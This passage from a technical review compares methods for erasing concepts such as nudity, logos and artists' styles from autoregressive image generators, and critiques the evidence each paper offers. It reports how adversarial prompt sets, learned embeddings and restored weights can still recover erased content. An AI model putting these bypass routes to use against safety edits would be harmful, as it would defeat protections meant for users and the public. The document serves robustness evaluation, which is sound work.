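$$p_{\text{target}}(x_k) \;\propto\; p_{\theta^*}(x_k \mid \hat{x}_{<k})\left[\frac{p_{\theta^*}(x_k \mid \hat{x}_{<k})}{p_{\theta^*}(x_k \mid \hat{x}_{<k}, c)}\right]^{\eta} \;\propto\; \frac{p_{\theta^*}(x_k \mid \hat{x}_{<k})}{p_{\theta^*}(c \mid \hat{x}_{<k}, x_k)^{\eta}}$$

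ESD starts from this same formula, applied here to the next token instead of a whole picture. Suppose a token that decodes to a swirl of paint has probability 0.2 with Van Gogh's name in the prompt and 0.1 without it. At $\eta = 1$, the target halves the token's weight relative to tokens that the name doesn't affect. At $\eta = 10$, the usual setting for Janus-Pro, it divides that weight by about a thousand. A diffusion model can only approximate the formula through its noise predictions, but a token-by-token generator can apply it directly to the probabilities, so this part of ESD carries over well.

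Shakibania and colleagues describe a direct copy of ESD in which the prediction without the name continues the visual tokens of a different picture, generated from the empty prompt. Halfway through, one prediction may be for a picture of a village and the other for a picture of a bowl of fruit, so the difference between them has little to do with Van Gogh. When the researchers trained Liquid on such targets to erase the Coca-Cola logo, image quality collapsed well before the logo disappeared. They say EAR has the same flaw. Their remedy, aligned visual prefixes, computes both predictions from the same visual tokens, as in the formula above. *Closing the Safety Gap* uses a related remedy for coarse-to-fine generators, supplying reference visual tokens to stabilise training.

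ESD, however, does not have this problem, because it makes both of its predictions about the same partly denoised picture. Aligned prefixes restore a feature of ESD that the "direct copy" had lost, so the copy's failure is weak evidence that ESD's underlying idea transfers badly.

Each ESD update trains on one denoising step, which involves the whole picture, while one position in Liquid's sequence is only one token out of 1,024. With aligned prefixes and updates on isolated tokens, the logo showed no sign of disappearing in the first 40 updates. When Shakibania and colleagues trained on every position of a generated picture at once (a full rollout), the logo disappeared in fewer than 20. This may be because the model spreads the concept across the sequence, but a full rollout also supplies 1,024 times as many training signals per update, which could explain the speed on its own.

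The last change concerns the loss. One could draw a single token from the target distribution and train the model to predict it, using the usual cross-entropy loss. Obliviate instead matches the whole distribution at every position, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{target}}^{(k)}\,\big\|\,p_\theta^{(k)}\big)$$

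On Liquid, the cross-entropy and KL losses suppressed nudity about equally well. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, 5.26 percent of images still contained nudity with cross-entropy and 3.15 percent with KL, while on I2P prompts cross-entropy did slightly better. The losses differed mainly in how much they degraded image quality. Cross-entropy raised the FID from 14.24 to 23.24, while KL raised it only to 15.41. This fits the earlier point that many visual tokens are nearly interchangeable. A loss that rewards one acceptable token and penalises its lookalikes changes parts of the picture unrelated to the concept.

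### Windows of tokens and pairs of pictures

Fan and colleagues, who developed EAR, had also found that training on randomly chosen patches degraded Janus-Pro's images. In windowed gradient accumulation, they divide the sequence of visual tokens into windows and update the model only after adding up the loss over a whole window. They then use thresholded loss masking to discard any window whose loss is below 0.05, because they assume it shows something unrelated to the concept.

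The best window length was 24 tokens for Van Gogh's style, 48 for churches and 100 for nudity. Each row of a Janus-Pro picture has 24 tokens, so these windows cover one row, two rows and just over four. Fan and colleagues suggest that the best length depends on how much of the picture the concept occupies, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a style occupies the whole picture and had the shortest window. Perhaps one row of brushwork is enough to show the style, while a body or a building needs more rows to be recognisable, but this is a guess based on only three concepts.

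It is also unclear how closely EAR follows ESD. The paper's stated goal is an ESD target that uses a prompt with a harmless substitute instead of the empty prompt. But the printed window loss is the squared distance between the new model's output for the concept prompt and the original model's output for the substitute prompt, with no reversed guidance term. Another passage describes a cross-entropy loss. If training used the printed loss, EAR trains Janus-Pro to treat "church" as the substitute, which is closer to what UCE does.

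The choice of weights supports the same conclusion. Fan and colleagues trained only five layers of the language model, because four were too few and eight or more damaged other concepts. The other layers were not changed, so they still contain any information they had about churches.

VCE does not use guidance at all. Han, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *VCE*, have LlamaGen generate pictures that contain the concept. A vision-language model then captions each picture while leaving the concept out, and LlamaGen generates a second picture from that caption. For a Van Gogh village, the second picture should show the village in an ordinary style. They made 800 such pairs for each concept category, and trained on them with a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language models that makes preferred outputs more likely relative to rejected ones:

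$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x')}{p_{\theta^*}(y^+ \mid x')} - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x')}{p_{\theta^*}(y^- \mid x')}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the harmless picture, $y^-$ the picture with the concept, $|y|$ the number of visual tokens, $\beta$ a strength setting and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The prompt $x'$ has some words randomly removed. Ordinary DPO sums the log-probabilities without dividing by $|y|$, which made training collapse. As in the likelihood example, a tiny change per token becomes a very large one over hundreds of tokens.

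When the dropped word is the painter's name, the loss makes his pictures less likely under a prompt that no longer mentions him. ESD and Obliviate never train that case, so VCE could in principle suppress a style on a wider range of prompts. In practice, word dropping seems to have a small effect. After Andy Warhol's style was erased, images from his prompts had a CLIP score of 25.14 with ordinary DPO, 24.43 with word dropping, and 21.74 when the loss was also averaged over tokens. For Rembrandt, the scores were 21.34, 21.29 and 20.25. Han and colleagues say that word dropping makes the model more robust to indirect references, but this comparison used only prompts written for the artists.

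The same training also worked on Flux, a diffusion model, cutting the number of exposed body parts NudeNet detected from 605 to 190. At least this objective can work on both kinds of generator.

### What the methods suppressed, and what they damaged

Fan and colleagues built a benchmark, the Erase Concept Generator and Visual Filter (ECGVF). Several language models write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, and Janus-Pro generates a picture from each prompt. Classifiers discard a pair if the first picture lacks the concept or the second contains it. EAR reduced the detection rate from 100 to 11 percent for churches and from 100 to 8 percent for Van Gogh's style. The unedited model's 100 percent rates probably reflect the filtering. The test prompts state the concept explicitly, so these results don't show whether EAR also works on paraphrases.

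The nudity test used 1,539 prompts from a different collection, Six-CD, many of them metaphorical or indirect. The detection rate fell from 57.7 to 24.8 percent, but the FID on everyday captions nearly doubled, from 25.4 to 50.4. FID rose much less when the erased concept was churches (29.6) or Van Gogh (32.3). The paper's main results compare EAR only with unedited Janus-Pro. Fan and colleagues' project page also refers to comparisons with Safe Latent Diffusion and later versions of Stable Diffusion, but gives no figures.

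Shakibania and colleagues later tested EAR's published nudity checkpoint alongside their own method. The table shows the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected nudity, and the FID on a separate set of 10,000 prompts. T2I-RiskyPrompt is a set of human-checked risky prompts. Supervised fine-tuning, a simple baseline, trains the model to answer a prompt containing the concept with the image for the same prompt with the concept removed.

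| | T2I-RiskyPrompt | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, unedited | 45.8 | 17.8 | 91.6 | 20.3 | 14.2 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 27.3 | 13.0 | 45.3 | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| with Obliviate | 3.7 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 15.4 |
| Emu3-Gen, unedited | 45.9 | 7.7 | 82.1 | 23.8 | 12.1 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 7.6 | 61.1 | 13.5 | 12.8 |
| with Obliviate | 5.0 | 1.2 | 11.6 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
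| Janus-Pro, unedited | 62.1 | 14.4 | 55.8 | 18.7 | 12.4 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 45.7 | 10.5 | 51.0 | 14.6 | 11.9 |
| with EAR | 28.3 | 6.0 | 11.6 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| with Obliviate | 18.1 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 12.3 |

Obliviate does best overall, with no measurable loss of general quality on Janus-Pro. EAR's high FID confirms the damage that its paper reports.

Obliviate's results on other concepts vary a lot. It reduced detection of the Coca-Cola logo from at least 87.8 percent to 5.2 percent on Liquid, 4.1 percent on Emu3-Gen and 0.2 percent on Janus-Pro. EAR, which Shakibania and colleagues trained for this concept with its official code, only reduced the rate on Janus-Pro from 87.8 to 85.6 percent. EAR is sensitive to window length, so a poor choice for logos might explain some of this. Obliviate was much less effective on gory content, which remained in 39.1 percent of Liquid's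 images, 56.8 percent of Emu3-Gen's and 77.8 percent of Janus-Pro's. For Van Gogh's style, simple supervised fine-tuning beat Obliviate on Emu3-Gen, with a lower CLIP score for the erased style (21.7 compared with 22.9).

VCE reduced the CLIP score for Van Gogh's style on LlamaGen from 27.0 to 21.2, while the score for other artists fell only from 26.7 to 25.7. On I2P prompts, it reduced the number of exposed body parts from 269 to 46. An adapted diffusion method called CRE reduced that number to 47, but left 34 exposed female breasts, compared with 5 for VCE.

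The object results are harder to interpret. Han and colleagues erased cars, cats, deer, dogs and horses, one at a time, and used CLIP to assign each picture to one of those five classes. A picture that contains none of them still gets a label, so random labelling would pick the erased class 20 percent of the time. With VCE, CLIP picked the erased class 4.7 to 22.2 percent of the time, which could mean that the object was completely removed or that it still appeared in a few pictures. The damage to the other classes is clearer. When VCE erased cats, deer or cars, CLIP recognised the other four classes at least 93 percent of the time, but this fell to 64 percent when it erased dogs and 62 percent when it erased horses.

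Han and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both argue that diffusion methods don't transfer to autoregressive models, but their baselines are a weak test of this. Han and colleagues applied Safe Latent Diffusion to LlamaGen's logits with its other settings unchanged, and it barely affected Van Gogh's style. Shakibania and colleagues tried over 100 configurations of the method and settled on a safety strength of 3, compared with the 100 to 3,000 recommended for diffusion. They also removed two features that assume the model revisits the same part of the picture at every step. Their version lowered the Ring-A-Bell rate on Liquid from 91.6 to 59.0 percent, which is a substantial improvement but still a poor result.

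The text encoder may explain another failure, that of AdaVD on LlamaGen. AdaVD alters the vectors that carry the prompt's content through the attention layers, and on LlamaGen it damaged other artists' styles more than it suppressed Van Gogh's. *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later version from the same group, reports the effects of masking different parts of the prompt's representation. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, masking the content words removed Snoopy. In Flux, masking either the content words or the end of the prompt did not reliably remove the concept, because T5 had spread it across the sequence. LlamaGen also uses a T5 encoder, so a method built around CLIP might fail there for reasons unrelated to token-by-token generation.

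### Does erasing one word erase the concept?

Fan and colleagues claim that single-word prompts are not enough to erase a concept from models built on a language model, because these models distinguish finer shades of meaning than diffusion models do. Their evidence is that the crude copy of ESD suppressed "nudity" but not "naked". They don't report how often such failures occur, test the same two words on Stable Diffusion, or measure how far apart the words lie inside either model.

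Obliviate provides a better test because Shakibania and colleagues erased nudity once with only the word "nudity" and once with a longer list of terms, including "naked body". The table shows the average detection rate across the four prompt collections.

| | Unedited | Erased with "nudity" | Erased with the longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 43.9 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Emu3-Gen | 39.9 | 27.8 | 4.8 |
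| Janus-Pro | 37.7 | 8.2 | 6.3 |

On Janus-Pro, the model Fan and colleagues made their claim about, using the single word worked nearly as well as using the list. It worked badly only on Emu3-Gen. The final settings for nudity used 30 updates on Emu3-Gen, compared with 400 on Janus-Pro and 1,000 on Liquid. If the single-word run was equally short, the edit may have been too weak to spread to related words.

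For Coca-Cola, erasure worked less well with the longer prompt, which described white calligraphic lettering on a red background and included the brand name. After training on it, the logo still appeared in 91.2 percent of Emu3-Gen's images and 54.5 percent of Liquid's, compared with 4.1 and 5.2 percent after training on "Coca-Cola logo". An edit trained on one phrase can therefore largely fail to carry over to another phrase that contains the same name. This supports a weaker version of Fan and colleagues' claim, in which the wording used for erasure matters a great deal but a longer description isn't automatically better.

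Diffusion models share this weakness with language models. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) reports that erasure based on a single keyword is insufficient in diffusion models. Training on varied prompts improved erasure, the preservation of other concepts and resistance to recovery attacks. UCE's weaker effect on paraphrases is a similar gap.

The problem of surviving synonyms overlaps with the residual-direction problem. If "naked" still produces nudity after erasure, the internal vectors for that word must contain something that later layers can use to draw it. But in Stable Diffusion, the direction survives because ESD and UCE don't change the text encoder. In Janus-Pro, the edit could have removed the direction from the vectors for "nudity" but not from those for "naked". Telling these explanations apart would require a classifier trained on the internal vectors for both words,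 before and after erasure, and none of the three papers reports one. The evidence so far is better explained by an edit that covers too few inputs, a known problem in diffusion models, than by anything specific to language models.

### Can the erased model still recognise the concept?

None of the three papers tests whether an erased model can still recognise or describe the concept in a picture. VCE could not test this on LlamaGen, which only generates images. EAR tests only generation, even though Janus-Pro can also answer questions about pictures.

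Obliviate comes closest to testing whether erasure removes a concept from the shared network or only stops the model from drawing it. In a further experiment on Janus-Pro, Shakibania and colleagues erased up to five object classes, including the tench (a fish) and the parachute, and ran POPE, a benchmark that checks whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture. The score stayed near its original 87.8, so erasure didn't noticeably harm general image understanding. This eases the concern that editing a network shared by image generation and understanding would damage both. But POPE doesn't test the erased classes specifically. It would be easy to show the model a photograph of a tench and ask what fish it is, and the answer would be evidence on that question.

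In the same experiment, erased objects also reappeared unintentionally. Shakibania and colleagues trained a small add-on to the weights, called an adapter, for each class and merged the adapters. With one or two classes erased, the detection rate was zero. With three, four and five, the average rose to 12.2, 25.1 and 47.6 percent, although nobody had given the model new pictures of the objects. This shows that later changes to the model can undo an erasure that looked complete. It doesn't prove that each adapter on its own had only hidden its object, because merging may weaken each adapter and restore some of the original weights' effect.

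### Which recovery tests have been run

The table lists the tests that the three papers report on erased token-by-token models.

| Test | Concepts tested |
|---|---|
| Prompts that name the concept | EAR: churches, Van Gogh. VCE: five artists, five objects. Obliviate: Coca-Cola, Van Gogh, up to five objects |
| Collections of risky prompts, many of them indirect | EAR and VCE: nudity. Obliviate: nudity, gore |
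| Adversarial prompts designed for diffusion models | EAR and Obliviate: nudity |
| Adversarial prompts optimised against the erased model | None |
| Learned embeddings | None |
| Completing a partial picture, or image input | None |
| Changed sampling settings | None |
| Looking for a residual direction, or adding one back | None |
| Fine-tuning to bring the concept back | None |
| Comparison with a model that never had the concept | None |

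The adversarial prompts come from Ring-A-Bell and MMA, both built to attack diffusion models. The Ring-A-Bell results are informative because its prompts produced nudity in most images from the unedited models. MMA is a weaker test because the unedited models produced nudity for only 19 to 24 percent of its prompts.

A prompt that works on Stable Diffusion may fail on an autoregressive model even before erasure. Fan and colleagues found that some odd prompts made Janus-Pro return much the same picture every time, a blue sky above a dark silhouette, both before and after erasure. A low detection rate on such prompts therefore doesn't show whether erasure worked.

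Obliviate's strong Ring-A-Bell results do not show whether it resists learned embeddings. On Stable Diffusion, AdvUnlearn and Receler resisted adversarial prompts but often failed against embeddings fitted to the erased model. Obliviate's loss, like ESD's, trains the model only on its response to the concept prompt, so it does not directly constrain the response to other inputs. Its success on Ring-A-Bell shows that the edit spreads to some other prompts, but an attack that learns an embedding can search a much larger space. Shakibania and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave attacks adapted to the erased model for future work.

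Training on full rollouts might make Obliviate more resistant to a partial picture. The visual tokens it trains on already contain the concept, so the model learns to steer away from a half-finished image in Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him. It gets no such training with neutral prompts, so an experimenter should run the partial-picture test with both kinds of prompt.

No published study appears to focus on recovering concepts from erased token-by-token generators. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) calls its recovery method cross-architecture, but the architectures are Stable Diffusion's U-Net and Flux's transformer, both of which are diffusion models. Zhou and colleagues tested adversarial prompts only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Lack of resources is unlikely to be the obstacle, because EAR's code and nudity checkpoint are public and Obliviate's final settings use between 30 and 1,000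 updates per concept.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) lists fine-tuning on data unrelated to the erased concept among its recovery methods. In diffusion models, this can bring the concept back. The method would be especially useful here because it avoids the main problem with most fine-tuning tests, which is that the model may simply learn the concept again. If Janus-Pro started drawing churches again after training on pictures of fruit, it would be very unlikely to have learned what a church looks like from those pictures.

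## Erasure experiments on coarse-to-fine generators

Coarse-to-fine generators need to be tested separately because they determine much of a picture in very few tokens. Infinity, the model used in most of the experiments, starts with a single token, then generates a two-by-two map of tokens. If the final map has 64 by 64 positions, the first token affects all 4,096, while a token in a six-by-six map affects about 114. Later maps mostly add detail. A diffusion model also tends to determine layout before texture, but it can still revise what it has generated, while Infinity's maps stay fixed.

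Infinity's tokens are also unusual because the transformer predicts each one as a string of bits instead of choosing it from a codebook of several thousand entries. It makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each bit, with 32 bits per token in the version with 2 billion parameters (Infinity-2B). An erasure loss therefore has to change many of these binary predictions.

### Errors that build up from map to map

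*Closing the Safety Gap* starts with a direct copy of diffusion-style erasure. Write $r_k$ for the $k$-th map, $c$ for a prompt that names the concept and $c_*$ for a similar prompt with a harmless substitute. At each scale, the copy trains the new model to respond to $c$ as the original responds to $c_*$:

$$L_{\text{naive}} = \mathbb{E}_k\,\big\|\,p_\theta(r_k \mid r_{<k},\, c) - p_{\theta^*}(r_k \mid r_{<k},\, c_*)\,\big\|^2$$

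Diffusion methods align individual denoising steps in much the same way, which works because the steps are relatively independent. In Infinity, a small change to an early map alters the input to every later one, and the errors accumulate across scales until the image collapses.

The remedy, called VARE, gives both models the same earlier maps during training. These auxiliary visual tokens, written $\bar r_{<k}$, come from the original model's picture for the harmless prompt:

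$$L_{\text{VARE}} = \mathbb{E}_k\,\big\|\,p_\theta(r_k \mid \bar r_{<k},\, c) - p_{\theta^*}(r_k \mid \bar r_{<k},\, c_*)\,\big\|^2$$

The two sides now differ only in the prompt, so the model mainly has to change how it responds to the concept's name. Shakibania and colleagues solved a similar problem in token-by-token generators, but they took the shared tokens from a picture that contains the concept. On Infinity, using maps from such a picture reduced the collapse but did not prevent it.

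The full method, S-VARE, replaces the squared error with a filtered cross-entropy loss. It turns the original model's predictions for the harmless prompt into definite bits and trains the new model to reproduce them, but it skips any token with fewer than 25 percent of its bits wrong, which means at most seven bits in a 32-bit token. This limit is consistent with Infinity's training, in which the random errors affect up to 30 percent of the bits. A second loss keeps the model's responses to harmless prompts close to the original's.

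The filter weakens erasure very little at this setting. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, nudity remained in 7.2 percent of images without the filter and 7.4 percent with it, and the FID on everyday captions improved from 33.6 to 32.8. Nudity rose to 21.7 percent with the limit at 50 percent of the bits, and to 40.2 percent with the limit at 75 percent.

Another experiment swapped the two types of loss, using KL divergence for erasure and cross-entropy for preservation, and the images collapsed. Shakibania and colleagues had found that KL did less damage than cross-entropy on Liquid. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the swap changed both losses at once.

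### How well the diffusion methods transfer

The S-VARE experiments used Infinity-2B, with 50 prompt pairs and 500 updates per concept. The older methods also ran inside the VARE framework, so they benefited from shared maps. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later made a similar comparison on Infinity-8B in *SACE*. They reimplemented S-VARE because they regarded it as closed-source, and trained ESD, UCE and Forget-Me-Not only on the first scale. The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier found the erased concept. For other objects, higher is better.

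| | Churches, 2B | Other objects, 2B | Van Gogh, 2B | Churches, 8B | Other objects, 8B | Van Gogh, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.2 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 97.0 | 73.2 | 64 |
| UCE | 92.8 | 71.2 | 68.2 | 95.0 | 72.6 | 18 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 12.2 | 60.5 | 34.4 | 88.0 | 71.9 | 28 |
| ESD-x | 3.8 | 58.1 | 16.2 | 93.0 | 72.1 | 48 |
| ESD-u | 4.2 | 50.3 | 14.6 | 98.0 | 73.0 | 20 |
| S-VARE | 4.4 | 75.7 | 8.2 | 88.0 | 71.7 | 46 |
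| SACE | – | – | – | 65.0 | 67.7 | 8 |

On Infinity-2B, ESD suppressed churches as effectively as S-VARE did, but it damaged the model's ability to draw other objects. *Closing the Safety Gap* claims that existing methods fail to generalise to these models, but its table supports only the narrower conclusion that most of the older methods suppress the concept but do too much damage elsewhere, once the shared maps stop errors from building up. UCE is the only one that hardly works.

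Most of S-VARE's advantage on churches comes from its filtered loss, which is designed for bits. With a plain squared error in the same framework, churches remained in 9.8 percent of images and recognition of other objects was 68.9 percent. The filtered loss reduced the first figure to 4.1 percent and raised the second to 73.5 percent. Adding the preservation loss raised them to 4.4 and 75.7 percent.

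When ten objects were erased one at a time, the same training reduced their average recognition rate from 77.9 to 2.5 percent. When the team erased all ten together, the rate was 3.7 percent. This is much better than Obliviate's result with merged adapters, where erased objects reappeared in almost half of the images after five erasures. Training on all the concepts together may be safer than merging separate edits.

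S-VARE also did well when all its training prompts for nudity used a single word, "naked". The number of sensitive body parts that NudeNet detected in images from new prompts fell from 158 to 5. The paper also shows example images in which prompts with synonyms no longer produced nudity, though it reports no detection rate for synonyms alone. These results are further evidence that one word can be enough for a generator with a language-model encoder.

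The results on Infinity-8B are far worse, but it is hard to say why, because the model is larger, the implementations differ, and ESD acted on only one scale. For S-VARE, I2P prompts allow a slightly better comparison, because three papers counted sensitive body parts in the images generated from them. The count fell by 73 percent in the original paper (from 362 to 97), by 59 percent on Infinity-8B in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (from 191 to 78), and by 46 percent in Yang and colleagues' version (from 282 to 152). S-VARE therefore reduces but does not eliminate this content on real users' prompts. The original figures for churches and Van Gogh still need independent confirmation.

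### Where a concept enters the picture

Yang and colleagues claim that the first scale permanently fixes every concept in the prompt and that later scales only refine them. They call this an axiom but also offer cross-attention evidence for it. For one prompt, attention to the concept's name was about 0.1 at the first scale. For each later scale, they subtracted the attention at the previous scale and kept only the increases. These increases were close to zero at the next three scales and later reached only about a ten-thousandth of the first scale's value.

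The subtraction makes this weak evidence. If every map attended to the name as strongly as the first did, all the increases would be zero and the measure would show nearly the same pattern. But cross-attention gives every map direct access to the prompt, so steady attention could still supply plenty of information about the concept.

They also argue that training on all scales gives the first token too weak a signal, because enlarging the maps dilutes its gradient. This seems mistaken, because backpropagating through the enlargement adds up the gradients from every position that a token covers. The first token should therefore receive a strong signal unless those gradients largely cancel. They also assume a loss on the finished picture, whereas VARE's loss acts on each map directly.

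The erasure method SACE computes its loss on the first map alone. One term shifts the logits for the concept prompt towards those for a neutral prompt, and another penalises nearly flat probabilities, which would make the model choose bits almost at random. In a study with 200 participants, the share of images judged to contain nudity fell from 97.7 to 17.5 percent with SACE. ESD-x reached 7.2 percent, but it raised the FID from 25.3 to 52.2, while SACE lowered it to 23.5.

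The drop in Van Gogh's style from 64 to 8 percent is more surprising, since brushstrokes would seem to depend on later maps. The first token may set the style that later maps render, but Infinity uses the same weights at every scale, so training on the first map also changes how the model generates the others. The result doesn't show that the first map alone determines the style. It also undermines the paper's claim that restricting the loss to one scale guarantees that later textures remain unchanged.

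Churches remained in 65 percent of images after SACE, which is a problem for the axiom. If later maps only refined what the first had fixed, a successful edit to the first map should have removed the churches. The training may have been too weak, or later maps may have restored the churches from the prompt. The ESD results fit the second explanation, since about 4 percent of churches remained after training on all scales and over 90 percent after training on only the first. However, the other differences between the two papers could also be responsible.

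*ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar observation but intervenes in nearly the opposite way. An early token covers so much of the picture that it has to represent unwanted and unrelated content together, such as a body and the beach behind it, so changing the token changes both. The method therefore leaves the first two maps alone and intervenes from the third map to somewhere between the sixth and the eighth. By the last few maps, the model is mostly refining details, and it is too late to change much.

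ScaleErasure runs the model twice more at the chosen scales, once with the name of the unwanted concept and once with a safe alternative. It selects tokens whose cross-attention matches the unwanted concept better than unrelated ones such as "sky" or "beach". Within those tokens, it selects the bits for which the user's prompt and the unwanted concept give nearly the same logits. For these bits only, it replaces the usual guidance with

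$$\ell = \ell_u + s\,(\ell_{\text{safe}} - \ell_{\text{unsafe}})$$

where $\ell_u$ is the logit without a prompt and $s$ the guidance strength. Because the extra passes stop early, generation takes only 9 percent longer, compared with 35 percent if they continue to the end.

Wang and colleagues report more precise erasure than adapted baselines. Their intervention removed the concept despite starting at the third map, so the first map had not fixed the concept irrevocably.

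*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* provides better causal evidence. Its method, LoCo, measures how much the concept's words contribute to the output of cross-attention at each layer, scale and position. The measure accounts for both the attention each word receives and the size of what it passes on, and it doesn't subtract earlier maps. The researchers then replaced the text with a matching neutral prompt in the 5 percent of places with the highest scores.

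| Places where the text was replaced | CLIP score for the concept | CLIP score for the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Highest-scoring 5 percent | 0.185 | 0.311 |
| Random 5 percent | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Lowest-scoring 5 percent | 0.282 | 0.311 |

The places were also fairly specific to each concept. For four concepts, including Van Gogh's style and the Eiffel Tower, the places selected for different prompts about the same concept overlapped by 84 percent on average (intersection divided by union). The overlap between different concepts was 4 percent.

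The paper reports that 94.7 percent of the concept's signal occurs in the first two scales. Those two maps together have only five positions per layer, while the last map alone has about a thousand, so most of the selected 5 percent must lie in later maps. The paper describes these later places as refinements, but its comparison suggests that scale alone is not enough to locate a concept. Fine-tuning selected by scale alone left 159 of 211 detected body parts and raised the FID from 29.3 to 48.2. Selecting by layer, scale and position left 75, with an FID of 29.9.

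The three papers agree that the earliest maps hold much of the picture's meaning, but they don't agree that those maps fully determine it. SACE trains on the first map, ScaleErasure avoids the first two, and LoCo needs particular locations at several scales. All three methods can suppress a concept because the prompt influences the picture at every scale, so an edit can block the concept early or overwrite it later. A cleaner experiment would switch from a concept prompt to a neutral one after one map, two maps and so on, then do the reverse. The detection rates would show how much of each concept is determined by each point, and whether this differs between styles and objects.

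### One edit on diffusion and autoregressive models

The closest thing to a like-for-like comparison across architectures is *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, which applies one method, BLOCK, to Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and both sizes of Infinity. In all four models, the text encoder's output passes through a narrow layer on its way to the image network. BLOCK replaces this layer with a transcoder, a wider layer that imitates the original while using only a few features at a time:

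$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is a text vector, $y$ is what the image network receives, and TopK keeps the 32 largest values. To erase Van Gogh's style, BLOCK finds the features that activate on his name and changes their columns in $W_{\text{dec}}$ so that together they produce the output for an empty token. Training the transcoder doesn't involve the image network and takes about 10 minutes for Infinity-2B and 100 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Each erasure then takes about a second.

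The paper scores removal as the share of images in which a classifier does not find the concept. This is misleading for styles, because the classifier often misses them in the unedited models' images too. It recognised the intended style in only 31.8 percent of images from unedited Flux, which would therefore score about 68 percent for removal. The table therefore converts the scores to detection rates and adds the unedited models. LocoEdit, which is unrelated to LoCo, is an older method that edits only the layers most relevant to the concept.

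| Percent | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Flux | Infinity-2B | Infinity-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased styles: unedited | 62.1 | 31.8 | 38.8 | 63.2 |
| LocoEdit | 58.5 | 33.6 | 18.7 | 19.9 |
| UCE | 38.2 | 32.6 | 31.4 | 23.3 |
| BLOCK | 30.4 | 11.4 | 13.2 | 14.6 |
| Erased objects: unedited | 94.3 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 96.4 |
| LocoEdit | 62.1 | 64.3 | 14.3 | 11.3 |
| UCE | 15.6 | 12.6 | 27.5 | 24.7 |
| BLOCK | 32.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
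| Other objects kept: LocoEdit | 85.8 | 91.2 | 68.1 | 70.5 |
| UCE | 82.2 | 82.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |
| BLOCK | 93.0 | 96.6 | 84.5 | 95.7 |

After this conversion, neither LocoEdit nor UCE seems to have removed any style from Flux. BLOCK about halved the detection of styles on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and did better on the other three models. It left object detection below 10 percent on Flux and both Infinity models, but at 32 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Flux therefore resembles Infinity more than the other diffusion model. Whether a model uses diffusion or autoregression doesn't seem to matter much, at least for this method and ordinary prompts.

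Among the older methods, LocoEdit suppressed objects much better on Infinity than on the diffusion models, while UCE did the reverse. Both damaged other objects more on Infinity. But LocoEdit's usual way of finding the relevant layers doesn't work on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, so the experiments used a substitute there. The text encoders also differ, since only the diffusion models include CLIP.

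UCE's results on Infinity-2B also conflict between papers. In the BLOCK experiments, UCE reduced detection of erased objects from 95.6 to 27.5 percent, but in *Closing the Safety Gap*, churches still appeared in 92.8 percent of images after erasure with UCE. *Closing the Safety Gap* attributes this failure to the T5 encoder and the image transformer being too robust to changes in word vectors. As with Flux, the groups probably applied different versions of UCE, so the earlier failure is weak evidence about the architecture.

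The paper also claims that BLOCK is robust to adversarial prompts. The next table shows how often Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded on each model.

| Ring-A-Bell success (%) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Flux | Infinity-2B | Infinity-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.1 | 28.4 | 36.5 | 56.3 |
| LocoEdit | 57.4 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| UCE | 43.4 | 24.5 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| BLOCK | 25.2 | 15.6 | 21.2 | 19.8 |

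BLOCK did best on every model, but between 16 and 25 percent of the attacks still succeeded, and its lead over the older methods was small on the two Infinity models. "Reduced vulnerability" would describe these results more fairly than "robustness". The team ran two other attacks, MMA and UnlearnDiff, only on the diffusion models. After BLOCK, MMA succeeded 37.2 percent of the time on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 18.9 percent on Flux, while UnlearnDiff succeeded 34.7 percent of the time on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 12.3 percent on Flux.

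S-VARE appears to resist such prompts better than BLOCK. On Infinity-2B, it cut the Ring-A-Bell rate by 90 percent, from 75.9 to 7.4, while BLOCK cut it by 42 percent. This comparison is rough, because the unedited rates differ so much that the two papers must have used different prompts or detectors. Still, an advantage for S-VARE would make sense, because it retrains part of the image network, while BLOCK redirects only the features that respond to particular words, which adversarial prompts can avoid.

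The abstract's other major claim is that the edit "remains persistent under white-box access", meaning access to the weights. The paper bases this on the design, since a model still works after someone detaches an add-on filter, but Infinity can't generate an image from a prompt without the layer that carries its text. However, as with TEA's edited encoder, anyone with the weights could put back the original part, and a learned embedding could enter after the transcoder and bypass it. The paper's robustness section uses only adversarial prompts, so it doesn't test either possibility. BLOCK is harder to remove by accident than a separate filter, but it leaves the image network unchanged, including everything it learned about Van Gogh's brushwork.

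### Which recovery tests bear on destruction

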